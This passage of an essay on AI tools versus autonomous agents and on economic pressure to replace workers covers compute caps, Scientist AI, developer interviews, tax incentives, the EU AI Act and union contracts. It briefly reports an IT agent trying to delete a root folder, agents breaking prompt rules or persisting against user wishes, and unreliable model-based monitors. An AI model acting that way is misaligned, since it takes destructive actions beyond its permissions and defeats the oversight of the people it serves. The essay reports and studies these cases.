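Aguirre would prefer mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. When he wrote in 2025, engineers could prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he hoped that AI would extend this to much larger ones. A proof could show that the off switch works as specified. Proving that an agent will never harm a customer would be much harder, because someone would first have to define harm mathematically.

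### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, wants to remove the AI's goals as well as the loop. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain observations without trying to change anything or please anyone. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a second component answers questions by taking all the plausible theories into account:

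probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

One use of Scientist AI would be to check an agent's actions before they happen. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder on a hospital's computer. Scientist AI gives a 70 percent probability to the theory that the folder holds temporary files, in which case deletion has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. It gives 30 percent to the theory that the folder holds the only copy of some patients' records, in which case the chance of harm is 90 percent. The total probability of harm is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 27 percent, so the hospital's software blocks the deletion. A system that used only the most likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1 percent, and the software would have allowed the deletion.

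This is an improvement on a language model that imitates a confident human answer. It also avoids the problem in Yudkowsky's example of the despairing patient, because the design doesn't reward an answer for its effect on the reader.

However, the calculation is only as good as the theories. If none of them includes the possibility that another hospital is using the folder, the estimate will be wrong, and people most need the warning in unfamiliar situations. Gwern's argument about learning also applies, because a scientist has to choose experiments, and a system that can only recommend them will learn more slowly than one that runs its own laboratory.

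The proposal also can't prevent someone from turning Scientist AI into an agent. They could write a program that asks it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. Scientist AI itself would still have no goals, but the combined system would be an agent, and probably a very good one. LawZero could refuse to allow this with its own system, but a company that copied the design could allow it.

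### What happened when agents went on sale

By 2026 agents were standard products, and their developers had to decide how much to let them do. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who built agents for users and had worked on the risks. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and described its causes, its consequences and what the team had done about it.

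| What developers described | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Making the agent less adaptable, for example with fixed steps | 15 |
| Limiting the software and data it could reach, or how it used them | 8 |
| Limiting its autonomy, usually by asking a person to approve actions | 7 |
| Giving it simpler goals | 5 |
| Safety measures that reduced the agent's performance | 12 |
| Safety measures that added engineering work | 22 |

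The number of developers who limited autonomy, seven, doesn't show how common approval steps are, because the developers interviewed discussed one risk each and all worked for the same company. The interviews are more informative about the drawbacks of limiting agents. One developer said that an agent becomes less valuable the more its makers limit its tools. Another team had replaced its adaptable agent with a predefined workflow, which left it with something close to ordinary software.

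Many of the alternatives to human approval relied on more AI. Some teams had a second model check the first, and 17 developers worried that such controls were inconsistent. The developers also prioritized risks to the product, such as errors and security failures, over wider risks such as job loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers make products more agentic to increase their value, then reduce that agency to contain the risks.

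One developer said a cybersecurity team had caught their IT agent trying to find and delete a root folder, the folder that contains everything else on a system. Fourteen developers worried that agents would leak company secrets or personal information, mainly through the software they use.

Eight participants in Lee and colleagues' study raised the problem that an agent may break the rules its developers set, which bears more directly on whether people can keep control. Developers typically write these rules into the agent's prompt, and one said they were not really constraints because the agent could violate them. Sixteen participants worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and eight about who would be responsible when an agent did something wrong.

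One incident and a list of worries are evidence against the view that written instructions are enough to limit what an agent does, though they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. To count as a tool, an agent must at least have reliable limits on what it does.

### Whether the problem is the technology or the incentives

An AI system that only answers questions does not turn itself into an agent. Somebody has to write the code that runs it in a loop, connect it to a bank account, and let it continue without waiting for a person. In that sense a tool is stable, and the pressure to change it comes from people who gain by doing so.

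A company under pressure to turn its tool into an agent can now do so easily, with a short program and a model that thousands of others also use. In 2012 it was reasonable to think that this would take a different kind of machine, which a regulator might have noticed. Training models for long tasks adds a second problem, because a model that has learned to persist may keep going when its user wants it to stop and ask.

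People are likely to keep the approval step where it saves more than it costs. As a rough example, suppose a check takes $2 of an employee's time and always catches the error. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions and the mistake costs $500, each check saves only 50 cents on average, so the company will drop it. If the mistake costs $1 million, each check saves $1,000 on average, so the company will keep it. This fits Drexler's expectation that people will keep large decisions and hand over small, frequent ones.

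As AI agents become more reliable, companies have less reason to check even the agents' large decisions. If an agent's error rate falls to one in a million, checking a million-dollar action saves only $1 on average, and a company that cares only about money will stop checking. Whether that matters depends partly on how reliable the agent really is and partly on who is harmed by its mistakes. When an agent exposes patients' records, much of the harm falls on the patients, so the company doesn't count it. A law that made the company pay for that harm would keep some checks in place for longer.

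Tools therefore stop being tools mainly because of present incentives, but removing the worst of those incentives would not restore the arrangement Karnofsky described. Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would have its accountant approve the large transfers but let the agent handle thousands of small invoices, which may have been most of the accountant's work.

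## Why companies build replacements

A company that lets an AI agent pay small invoices saves part of an accountant's wages. That saving is the most obvious reason to build AI that replaces people, but a tool that doubled what the accountant could do would also be worth a lot of money. Economists have looked for other forces that favour replacement, some of which operate even when replacement makes the economy as a whole poorer.

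### Why researchers imitate people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if its answers to questions were indistinguishable from a person's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs have pursued some version of this goal ever since, partly for practical reasons. A professor choosing a project for a graduate student wants something new, useful and achievable, and a task that people already do must be possible and is probably useful. Philosophers supplied more targets by listing things they said computers would never do, such as playing master-level chess, recognising speech or writing poems.

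Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is often both harder and less valuable than building machines that do what people can't. Comforting a baby and picking the ripest blueberry are hard to imitate because people evolved these skills over millions of years, whereas machines can search billions of web pages, which no person can do. He imagines an inventor in Greece 3,500 years ago automating every job of the time, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had leisure but nothing like modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

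This thought experiment is less persuasive for AI that can do new things. The Greek machines only repeated existing work, but general-purpose models already design proteins that no biologist had made. A machine that can do both new and existing work could replace people without stopping progress.

### How imitation shifts bargaining power

Employees can bargain partly because they know things their employer doesn't. No one person can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so companies have to spread the knowledge among many people. They can't buy it outright because it stays in those people's heads. Brynjolfsson draws here on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls something indispensable to production can demand a higher income and a say in decisions. If a company records how its best technicians diagnose faults and trains a model on the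 records, it owns a copy of that knowledge and needs them less.

Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is a situation in which people who have lost power this way cannot get it back. Sharing the income from AI wouldn't restore that power, since the owners could later stop paying. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade. Economists had proposed compensating the workers and regions that lost from it, but the winners gained power and went back on that part of the deal.

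The trap is a form of gradual disempowerment that can begin inside a single company. It can begin before anyone loses a job, because a technician whose employer could switch to the model next month has little leverage to ask for a raise today.

### When automation pays a firm but not the economy

Acemoglu and colleagues ask why companies don't buy more pro-worker tools, since more productive workers should also raise profits. Part of their answer is "rents", the amount by which a worker's pay exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a specialist $80 an hour, the specialist's next-best job pays $50, and a machine that does the same work costs $60. The firm saves $20 an hour by buying the machine, and the specialist loses $30 an hour by moving to the other job. Together they are $10 an hour worse off, because a machine that costs $60 has replaced someone whose time was worth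 only $50 elsewhere.

A manager who answers to shareholders has a strong reason to buy technology that replaces workers who are paid more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at the tasks these workers do. A company in conflict with a union has a further reason to automate, since a pro-worker tool would make the union's members more essential.

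Helping workers also tends to require more from a company than automating a task does. Brynjolfsson writes that for each dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine on training and other intangible human capital. Competitors can then hire away the trained workers, which isn't a risk with software. Automating an existing task is also easy to test, because a manager can compare its cost before and after. Labour is the largest item in most companies' budgets, and investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

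Developers respond to what these customers want. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading AI companies have built their expertise and sales around automation, so continuing is easier for them than changing direction. Start-ups have reason to follow because they often build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell them their technology. A pro-worker tool may still need years of investment when an automating product is ready to sell. Some workers will also resist a tool that makes them learn new skills.

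The economists' last explanation is ideological. They think the AI field treats AGI as its highest goal, which draws money and talent away from tools for workers. Expecting AGI can also discourage customers from investing in these tools. An airline that expects machines to do all maintenance in five years has little reason to develop a better assistant for its mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that AGI was anywhere close. Agents have improved enough since then that the airline's forecast might be reasonable. If it is, a change of ideology would not lead the airline to invest in the assistant.

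The argument about rents is the best supported of these explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotes for the claim that too much AI investment goes into automation, and they admit that no authoritative estimates exist.

### How taxes tilt the choice

Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of labour or $115 of software. Without taxes it would employ a person. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of labour and 5 percent to the cost of software, the person costs $125 and the software $120.75, so the company automates and saves $4.25. The government collects $19.25 less in tax. The company keeps $4.25 of that, and the other $15 pays for the extra resources the software uses.

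These rates are illustrative but close to published estimates. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective tax rate on American labour between 25.5 and 33.5 percent. For software and equipment, the rate fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half the decline came from rules that let companies deduct more of an investment's cost early on. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the corporate rate for software at 1.8 percent under the tax law passed in 2025.

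With labour at $125 after tax, each of these rates gives a highest price at which the company would still choose software.

| Tax on software | Period | Company automates if the software costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2000 | $104.17 |
| 10 percent | 2010s | $113.64 |
| 5 percent | After the 2017 reform | $119.05 |
| 1.8 percent | Under the 2025 law | $122.79 |

The rates didn't fall as smoothly as the table suggests. The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full cost of software immediately, but after five years the share they could deduct immediately began to shrink. By 2025 the rate on packaged software was back up to 20.2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service, whose method differs from the economists'. The 2025 law made the full deduction permanent. The real tax on the software in the example would also be less than $5.75, because an effective tax rate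 applies to the return on an investment, not to its whole cost.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best tax rates for the United States would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to these rates from the 2010s system would raise employment by 4 percent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Labour's share fell by seven points in private business outside farming between 1980 and 2017, so the reform would reverse about a ninth of that fall.

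Adam Michel, a critic of taxes on AI, disputes that there is a bias to correct. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, he points out that companies have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct software immediately treats the two equally. The main remaining difference is the payroll tax on employers, and economists generally think workers bear most of that through lower pay. If the worker in the example bore the whole tax, the worker would take home $80 and the company would pay $100, so it would have no reason to buy the software.

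Michel is right about the deduction. The Congressional Research Service gives the same 1.8 percent rate for a company's investment in training its own staff as for software. Many companies also rent AI by the month, and they can deduct the rent at once whatever the rules for investments. But the worker in the example may refuse to work for $80, or the minimum wage may be higher, and then the worker loses the job because of the tax. Michel is less convincing when comparing an average federal tax rate of 17 percent on labour with average rates between the mid-20s and mid-30s on investment. The investment averages include tax on very profitable investments, while a company deciding whether to automate one more task cares about the tax on that task.

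The tax bias matters most when the machine is barely worth buying. If the software in the example cost $20, the company would buy it at any tax rate in the table. Taxes therefore help to explain so-so automation, but they will explain less as AI gets cheaper and better. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 changes would raise business investment by only about 1.4 percent. The 2025 law also increased the American research subsidy, which doesn't favour replacements because a company can claim it equally for developing an assistant.

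### What buyers do with AI

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude sorts samples of anonymised conversations by how the user worked with it. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, has Claude check their work, or asks Claude to explain something.

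| Edition | Delegated by users of the Claude website and app | Delegated by businesses through software connections |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 50 percent | 77 percent |
| January 2026 | 45 percent, with 52 percent collaborative | 75 percent |
| March 2026 | Slightly lower | Sharply lower |

The September figures come from Anthropic's first look at business use. The next two editions are *Economic primitives* by Anthropic (2026) and *Learning curves* by Anthropic (2026). Businesses delegate more because they mostly build Claude into software that runs without anyone typing, such as a program that answers billing questions. The sharp fall in March is hard to interpret because much of the business traffic by then came from Claude Code, a programming agent that splits each job into many small requests, which the index labels separately. Some of the fall may therefore reflect how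 the index counts requests rather than how companies work.

Anthropic's latest edition (2026), published in June, gives no new overall split. It rates how much Claude decides by itself from 1 to 5, and finds that people leave more to Claude Code than to the chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap remains when both products run the same model. The kind of product an AI developer builds therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer AI toward collaboration.

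The index classifies conversations, though, while a restriction would have to address effects on jobs. A mechanic who delegates paperwork has more time for repairs, while an executive who works closely with Claude on a database query may no longer need an analyst. Even if the index separated delegation from collaboration perfectly, it would not measure whether AI replaces workers or complements them.

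For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude and asked what the companies had done about staffing. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an agent took over checking. Another decided to do without junior analysts because its executives could query the data themselves.

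Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that, of the AI uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees. Nine companies cut outsourced work such as customer service and software development. At one company, employees hid how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten spare hours a week walking their dogs rather than give that time to their employer.

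The interviews suggest that most buyers want to grow rather than shrink their workforce. But a company that doubles its output without hiring has still replaced the people it would otherwise have hired. Anthropic also interviewed its own customers, and *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it chose them for variety, not to represent the economy.

### Mechanize's case for inevitability

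Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, wants to automate white-collar jobs "as fast as possible", a New York Times phrase quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had all worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reports that the head of the American branch of PauseAI, a campaign group, called Besiroglu a traitor for moving from Epoch AI to Mechanize. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, Mechanize works with leading AI laboratories and its backers include Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean.

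In *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025), Mechanize argues that people have much less choice over technology than they think. What gets built depends largely on what is physically possible and economically useful, so separate societies tend to arrive at the same inventions, as when farming and writing arose independently in the Americas and Eurasia. Mechanize therefore expects a company that sells only assistants to lose eventually to one that sells full replacements, and a country that forbids replacements to fall behind. In its view, people can choose only whether to bring about full automation sooner or wait for someone else to do it. Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett also welcomes full automation, and told an interviewer that if society becomes much wealthier, the gain outweighs the loss of jobs.

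The historical reply is that repeated invention shows which technologies people tend to discover, but not when they will arrive or how people will use them. Brynjolfsson notes that the market value of an hour of human work has grown more than tenfold since 1820. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but the number of pilots still rose because more people flew. The balance between automation and new tasks has also changed over time. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find less automation and more technology that raised workers' productivity in the four decades after the Second World War than in recent decades, and say taxes may have contributed to the change.

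The success of replacements in the market also doesn't prove that they are the better technology. Competition rewards whatever is profitable, and profit depends on taxes, wages and the law as well as on what a machine can do. The firm that paid $60 for a machine to replace a specialist whose best alternative work was worth $50 would beat its rivals on cost, even though its choice made the economy less productive. Brynjolfsson concludes that "the future is not preordained".

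These replies work well against the claim that the path is fixed, but less well against the claim about where it ends. Brynjolfsson warns that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. Part of his case rested on a study, done before present language models, that found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task. If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at new tasks as well as old ones, every company and country will face the pressure that Mechanize describes, and a policy that changes relative costs by a few percent won't remove it.

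Even then, Mechanize's argument doesn't show that delay is pointless. If full automation is inevitable, its benefits are too, so people still have to weigh getting cures sooner against the danger of rushing, as they do with Aguirre's proposed limit.

### When helping workers pays better

Companies do have some reasons to build products that complement workers, the most important being that AI still makes mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automated system has to work almost perfectly to be useful, while an assistant doesn't, because its user can catch errors. They mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away a PlayStation and stocking live fish. A shopkeeper using the same AI as an adviser could have ignored its bad suggestions.

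Legal liability strengthens the incentive to sell assistants rather than replacements. Suppose a developer can sell structural engineers an assistant for $60 per building, or sell property owners a service that replaces the engineer for $300. Engineers remain responsible for work they do with the assistant, but the developer pays $100,000 whenever the replacement makes a serious error. The replacement is more profitable only if it makes such an error on fewer than about one building in 417. If each error costs $10 million, the rate has to be below about one in 42,000. Liability can therefore keep a developer selling assistants for a long time where mistakes are very expensive, but it gives little protection to an illustrator, whose mistakes usually cost almost nothing.

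Trust also matters inside companies, because someone has to decide whether to rely on what AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and managers were looking for people with judgment. But the company was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and employees were building tools to monitor the agents. If those tools work well, the company will need fewer people to check the agents' work.

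Workers say that much of their job is still beyond AI. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June edition of the Anthropic index, respondents most often said AI would never manage judgment and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. Usage data partly support them. Claude wrote more per reply in conversations about the work of higher-paid occupations than in those about lower-paid work, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns, so they were still involved in the more valuable work. Still, more than a third of survey respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

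Resistance from the people who receive AI's work can also slow replacement. Huxiu describes employees who send colleagues long AI-written documents that take seconds to produce and much longer to understand. The interviewees called these documents "Claude grenades", and one colleague replied that he wasn't going to read AI emails. Clients may also object if a law firm sends them unreviewed AI drafts. One firm in the interviews has junior and senior lawyers review AI's first drafts together, which keeps the juniors employed and teaches them to judge the work. Clients who want a human lawyer will probably pay somewhat more for one, but fewer will do so as the price difference grows.

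The revenue available from assistants is also limited. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, a company might pay up to $100,000 for a full replacement. An assistant that raises the employee's output by 20 percent is worth about $20,000. To be worth as much as the replacement, it would have to let the employee do another $100,000 of work, usually work they couldn't do before. Acemoglu and colleagues want this kind of product, and it can be very profitable. But someone first has to discover the new work and find customers for it, while a company can calculate the savings from replacing an employee using its current payroll.

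A developer that makes good profits from assistants might still sell replacements. An AI company can sell the same general-purpose model to assist workers or to replace them, whereas an aircraft maker must choose whether to spend its factory's time on passenger planes or fighters. A customer who writes a blog post with Claude over 13 rounds and one who orders it with a single instruction both pay Anthropic, and the money from either can fund a more capable model.

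## Laws, contracts and limits that could hold the line

A developer that makes money from both AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them won't stop selling the second kind unless someone forbids it or makes it less profitable. Governments can cap how powerful AI systems become, restrict what people use them for, or change the taxes and government purchasing that make replacement attractive. Unions can negotiate restrictions into contracts. All of these measures depend on someone being able to detect violations, and it is much easier to detect a data centre full of chips than a therapist signing a treatment plan without reading it.

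### Caps on computing power

Aguirre would limit AI capability by capping computation. No one would be allowed to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations or run one faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and developers would have to report any model that exceeded a hundredth of either limit. No developer had reached the training limit when he wrote in March 2025.

Operations are easier to count than abilities, and large numbers of them require specialised chips that few companies can make. ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch these chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and Nvidia, AMD and Google design many of them. A regulator could have these companies build the limits into the hardware. A chip could be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could show where it is by how fast it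 answers a signal, since no reply travels faster than light. It could stop working unless the regulator kept renewing its licence. Some of these controls could reach existing chips through software updates, but Aguirre expects lasting ones to need new hardware.

He wants the United States to pause larger training runs first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries, overseen by an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Under his accounting rules, if a large model's answers are used to train a small one, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the large one. Otherwise, a company could evade the limit by training an enormous model and using its answers to teach a small one.

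The caps are most vulnerable to better algorithms. In a footnote, Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the most capable AI systems improve as fast, a cap won't stay useful for very long. The table applies that rate to his training limit.

| Years after the cap begins | Cap needed to keep models at the original level of ability |
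|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

After five years the cap would have to fall to roughly the computation used for an ordinary large model of early 2025. If the requirement fell fivefold each year, the cap would have to reach that level in less than three years. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the cap, but each cut would add companies to inspect and forbid something they had been free to do the year before. The cap gains time, as he says, but how much depends on a rate of progress that nobody controls.

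The limit on running models would do little to protect workers. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion operations to produce one. At Aguirre's limit, a single system could in theory produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Real chips would produce fewer, but a company could still replace a very large workforce while staying within the limit. Narrow scientific systems would also stay under the caps, since AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did.

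### Liability for the most dangerous systems

Aguirre doesn't expect the caps to be enough, because computation only roughly indicates what a system can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how risky it is. He would add strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, as the law already requires of people who transport explosives. Usually, someone injured by a product has to show that the company was at fault. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence.

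A developer could qualify for the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. This gives companies a reason to leave out one of the three dangerous properties, and Aguirre defines the exemptions strictly. A passive system must have very little ability to act alone even after modest modification, so a general-purpose model that a short program can turn into an agent would not qualify. A narrow system must be trained for a fixed and quite limited scope. AlphaFold would qualify as narrow, but MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, probably would not because it runs on a general-purpose model.

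The weak point is another exemption, for models that use less than about a tenth of the capped computation. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year, a model as capable as one at the original cap will qualify for that exemption after two and a half years. Its developer would then avoid strict liability, whatever the model could do, unless regulators had lowered the threshold by then.

Courts also can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. Prison for executives would add some deterrence, though Aguirre himself concludes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risk and that licensing has to follow. And liability wouldn't help an accountant whose employer switches to software, because a court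 wouldn't treat the switch as an injury.

Under the licensing scheme, a system strong in all three properties would need government approval before training and an off switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out multi-step tasks. By late 2026 some agents already on sale probably meet all three definitions, so regulators would have to apply the scheme to existing products too.

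### Europe's rules for uses and for models

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses, and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. The high-risk label attaches requirements to a use without forbidding it, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

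Classification starts from the intended purpose, which the European Commission defines as the use the provider describes in its own documents. It seems a company could evade the rules by describing a hiring tool as something else. Draft guidelines from 2026 are meant to prevent this. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a disclaimer won't help if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose, and a system with several uses needs an assessment for each.

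The law protects people from bad decisions about them, but it doesn't stop AI from competing with them for work. Software that ranks applicants for an accounting job is high-risk, for example, but software that replaces the accountant generally isn't.

One clause in the European Commission's *Article 6* text comes close to a legal definition of complementary use. A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk and, for instance, only does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed. An inspector could check whether the person finished first. Although the clause determines who makes the decision, it doesn't limit job cuts, since an employer whose staff work twice as fast with such a tool may still keep only half of them.

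The EU has been able to enforce its rules for AI models since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). But an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027 and AI inside regulated products until August 2028. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards that companies need. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment a mostly cosmetic way to buy time.

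According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to carry systemic risk under the EU AI Act, which brings extra duties. This threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, but models are allowed to exceed it. Aguirre complains that the Act does nothing to stop anyone from developing AGI, exempts military AI and has little power over American companies.

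The number also does not capture changes to a model that take little or no training computation. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only after using more than a third of the original training computation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Fine-tuning a model of a trillion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is less than a thousandth of what would trigger the rule, although it might restore a good deal of knowledge that the developer had filtered out. Putting the model in a loop to make it an agent takes no training computation.

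### A licence and two union contracts

In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI, almost fifty years after Weizenbaum objected to it. Therapists there may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 for each offence.

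Few laws separate complementary from substitutive use as clearly as the Illinois law. The state already decided who may call themselves a therapist, so the law only had to add that software can't be one. Its reach is narrower than its wording suggests, because people can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their marriage, and a company that never advertises therapy can argue that it doesn't provide any. The law also protects therapists' work most where therapists are scarce, and patients there have the strongest reason to want the software.

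Hollywood's screenwriters won a different kind of protection after their 2023 strike. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio might have used AI to write a bad first draft and then paid a writer the lower rate to fix it. Under the Writers Guild contract, the AI draft doesn't count when the studio works out the writer's pay and credit. The studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

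The contract protects writers by removing the savings from replacing them with AI, so nobody has to decide whether a given program helps writers or replaces them. But it covers only companies that signed it, it can't make them commission as many scripts as before, and it was due to expire in May 2026. This kind of protection has to be renegotiated every few years, and writers will have less bargaining power if AI scripts get better in the meantime.

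Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have a stronger position. They shut the ports for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified in February 2025 runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and ties some new semi-automated machinery to union jobs. A union can enforce these terms easily because anyone on the quay can see when a crane has no operator, and because a port can't move to another country, while a studio can commission a script anywhere.

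Both contracts protect workers who already had the power to strike, but the young applicants whom firms quietly decline to hire have no contract and nobody to call a strike for them.

### Changing what pays

Acemoglu and colleagues would rather change what companies find profitable than ban anything. They propose nine policy directions.

| Policy | How it could favour AI that helps workers |
|---|---|
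| Start with health care and education | Governments pay for much of both and can ask for tools that support staff. |
| Build AI expertise in government | Officials could judge what schools and hospitals are buying. |
| Fund research | Grants could pay for work on how people and AI collaborate. |
| Hold competitions | Rival teams could try different designs for a prize. |
| Even out taxes | Software would lose part of its advantage over staff. |
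| Enforce competition law | Start-ups would depend less on selling to companies built around automation. |
| Give workers a say | Unions could press for limits on untested AI and intrusive monitoring. |
| Protect workers' expertise | Employees would have some control over AI trained on their work. |
| Loosen licensing | Nurse practitioners with good tools could do more of what doctors do. |

Purchasing has the best record of these measures. In 2009 Congress offered American hospitals money to adopt electronic records and set penalties for those that didn't. Within a decade, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. This shows that a government can get a technology into hospitals quickly. It is weaker evidence that a government can control how the technology affects jobs, because that was not the program's aim.

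Research grants are small compared with what companies invest in AI. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, while companies were investing hundreds of billions a year by 2025. Acemoglu and colleagues think the federal money is enough to make a difference, and it may be for neglected questions about teamwork.

The proposal on expertise addresses Brynjolfsson's worry about companies that train models on their best technicians' work. If the technicians owned their know-how, they could demand payment for it or refuse to share it. However, an employer could require them to sign away those rights as a condition of the job, as many do with inventions. The first technician to accept a fee would also weaken the others' bargaining position, since the company needs only one good set of recordings.

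Competition policy could work against the other measures. More competition might help start-ups that build tools for workers enter the market, but it would also lower the price of AI, and cheaper AI reduces the most an employer will pay a person to do the same work.

AEI objects to the whole programme, arguing that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions that no official can foresee. Planners who design AI around today's jobs may prevent the jobs that would have come next. Spreadsheets, for example, created new careers in financial analysis instead of eliminating accountants. AEI wants the government to pay for training, keep markets competitive and strengthen safety nets, and it expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually.

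The objection is strong against officials who pick products. It is much weaker against a school authority, which has to buy some software and employ some number of teachers whatever it believes about planning. AEI also asks which market failure the policies would correct. Acemoglu and colleagues have an answer, because a firm can profit from replacing a well-paid specialist even when the replacement wastes resources. So-so automation may also do little to raise wages.

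The larger problem for safety is that these policies leave every product that replaces workers on the market. A subsidy for a tool that assists mechanics doesn't stop another airline from buying the headset that makes mechanics unnecessary.

### Why limits on use leak

A request to an AI model doesn't show how the output will be used. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a request for a persuasive email, which could be used to market a product or to steal passwords. Similarly, a request to summarise a chest X-ray looks the same whether a radiologist will read the summary or the hospital has dismissed its radiologists. The developer therefore can't enforce a ban on competing with humans inside the model, so somebody has to check how it is used at the hospital and at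 every other workplace that uses it.

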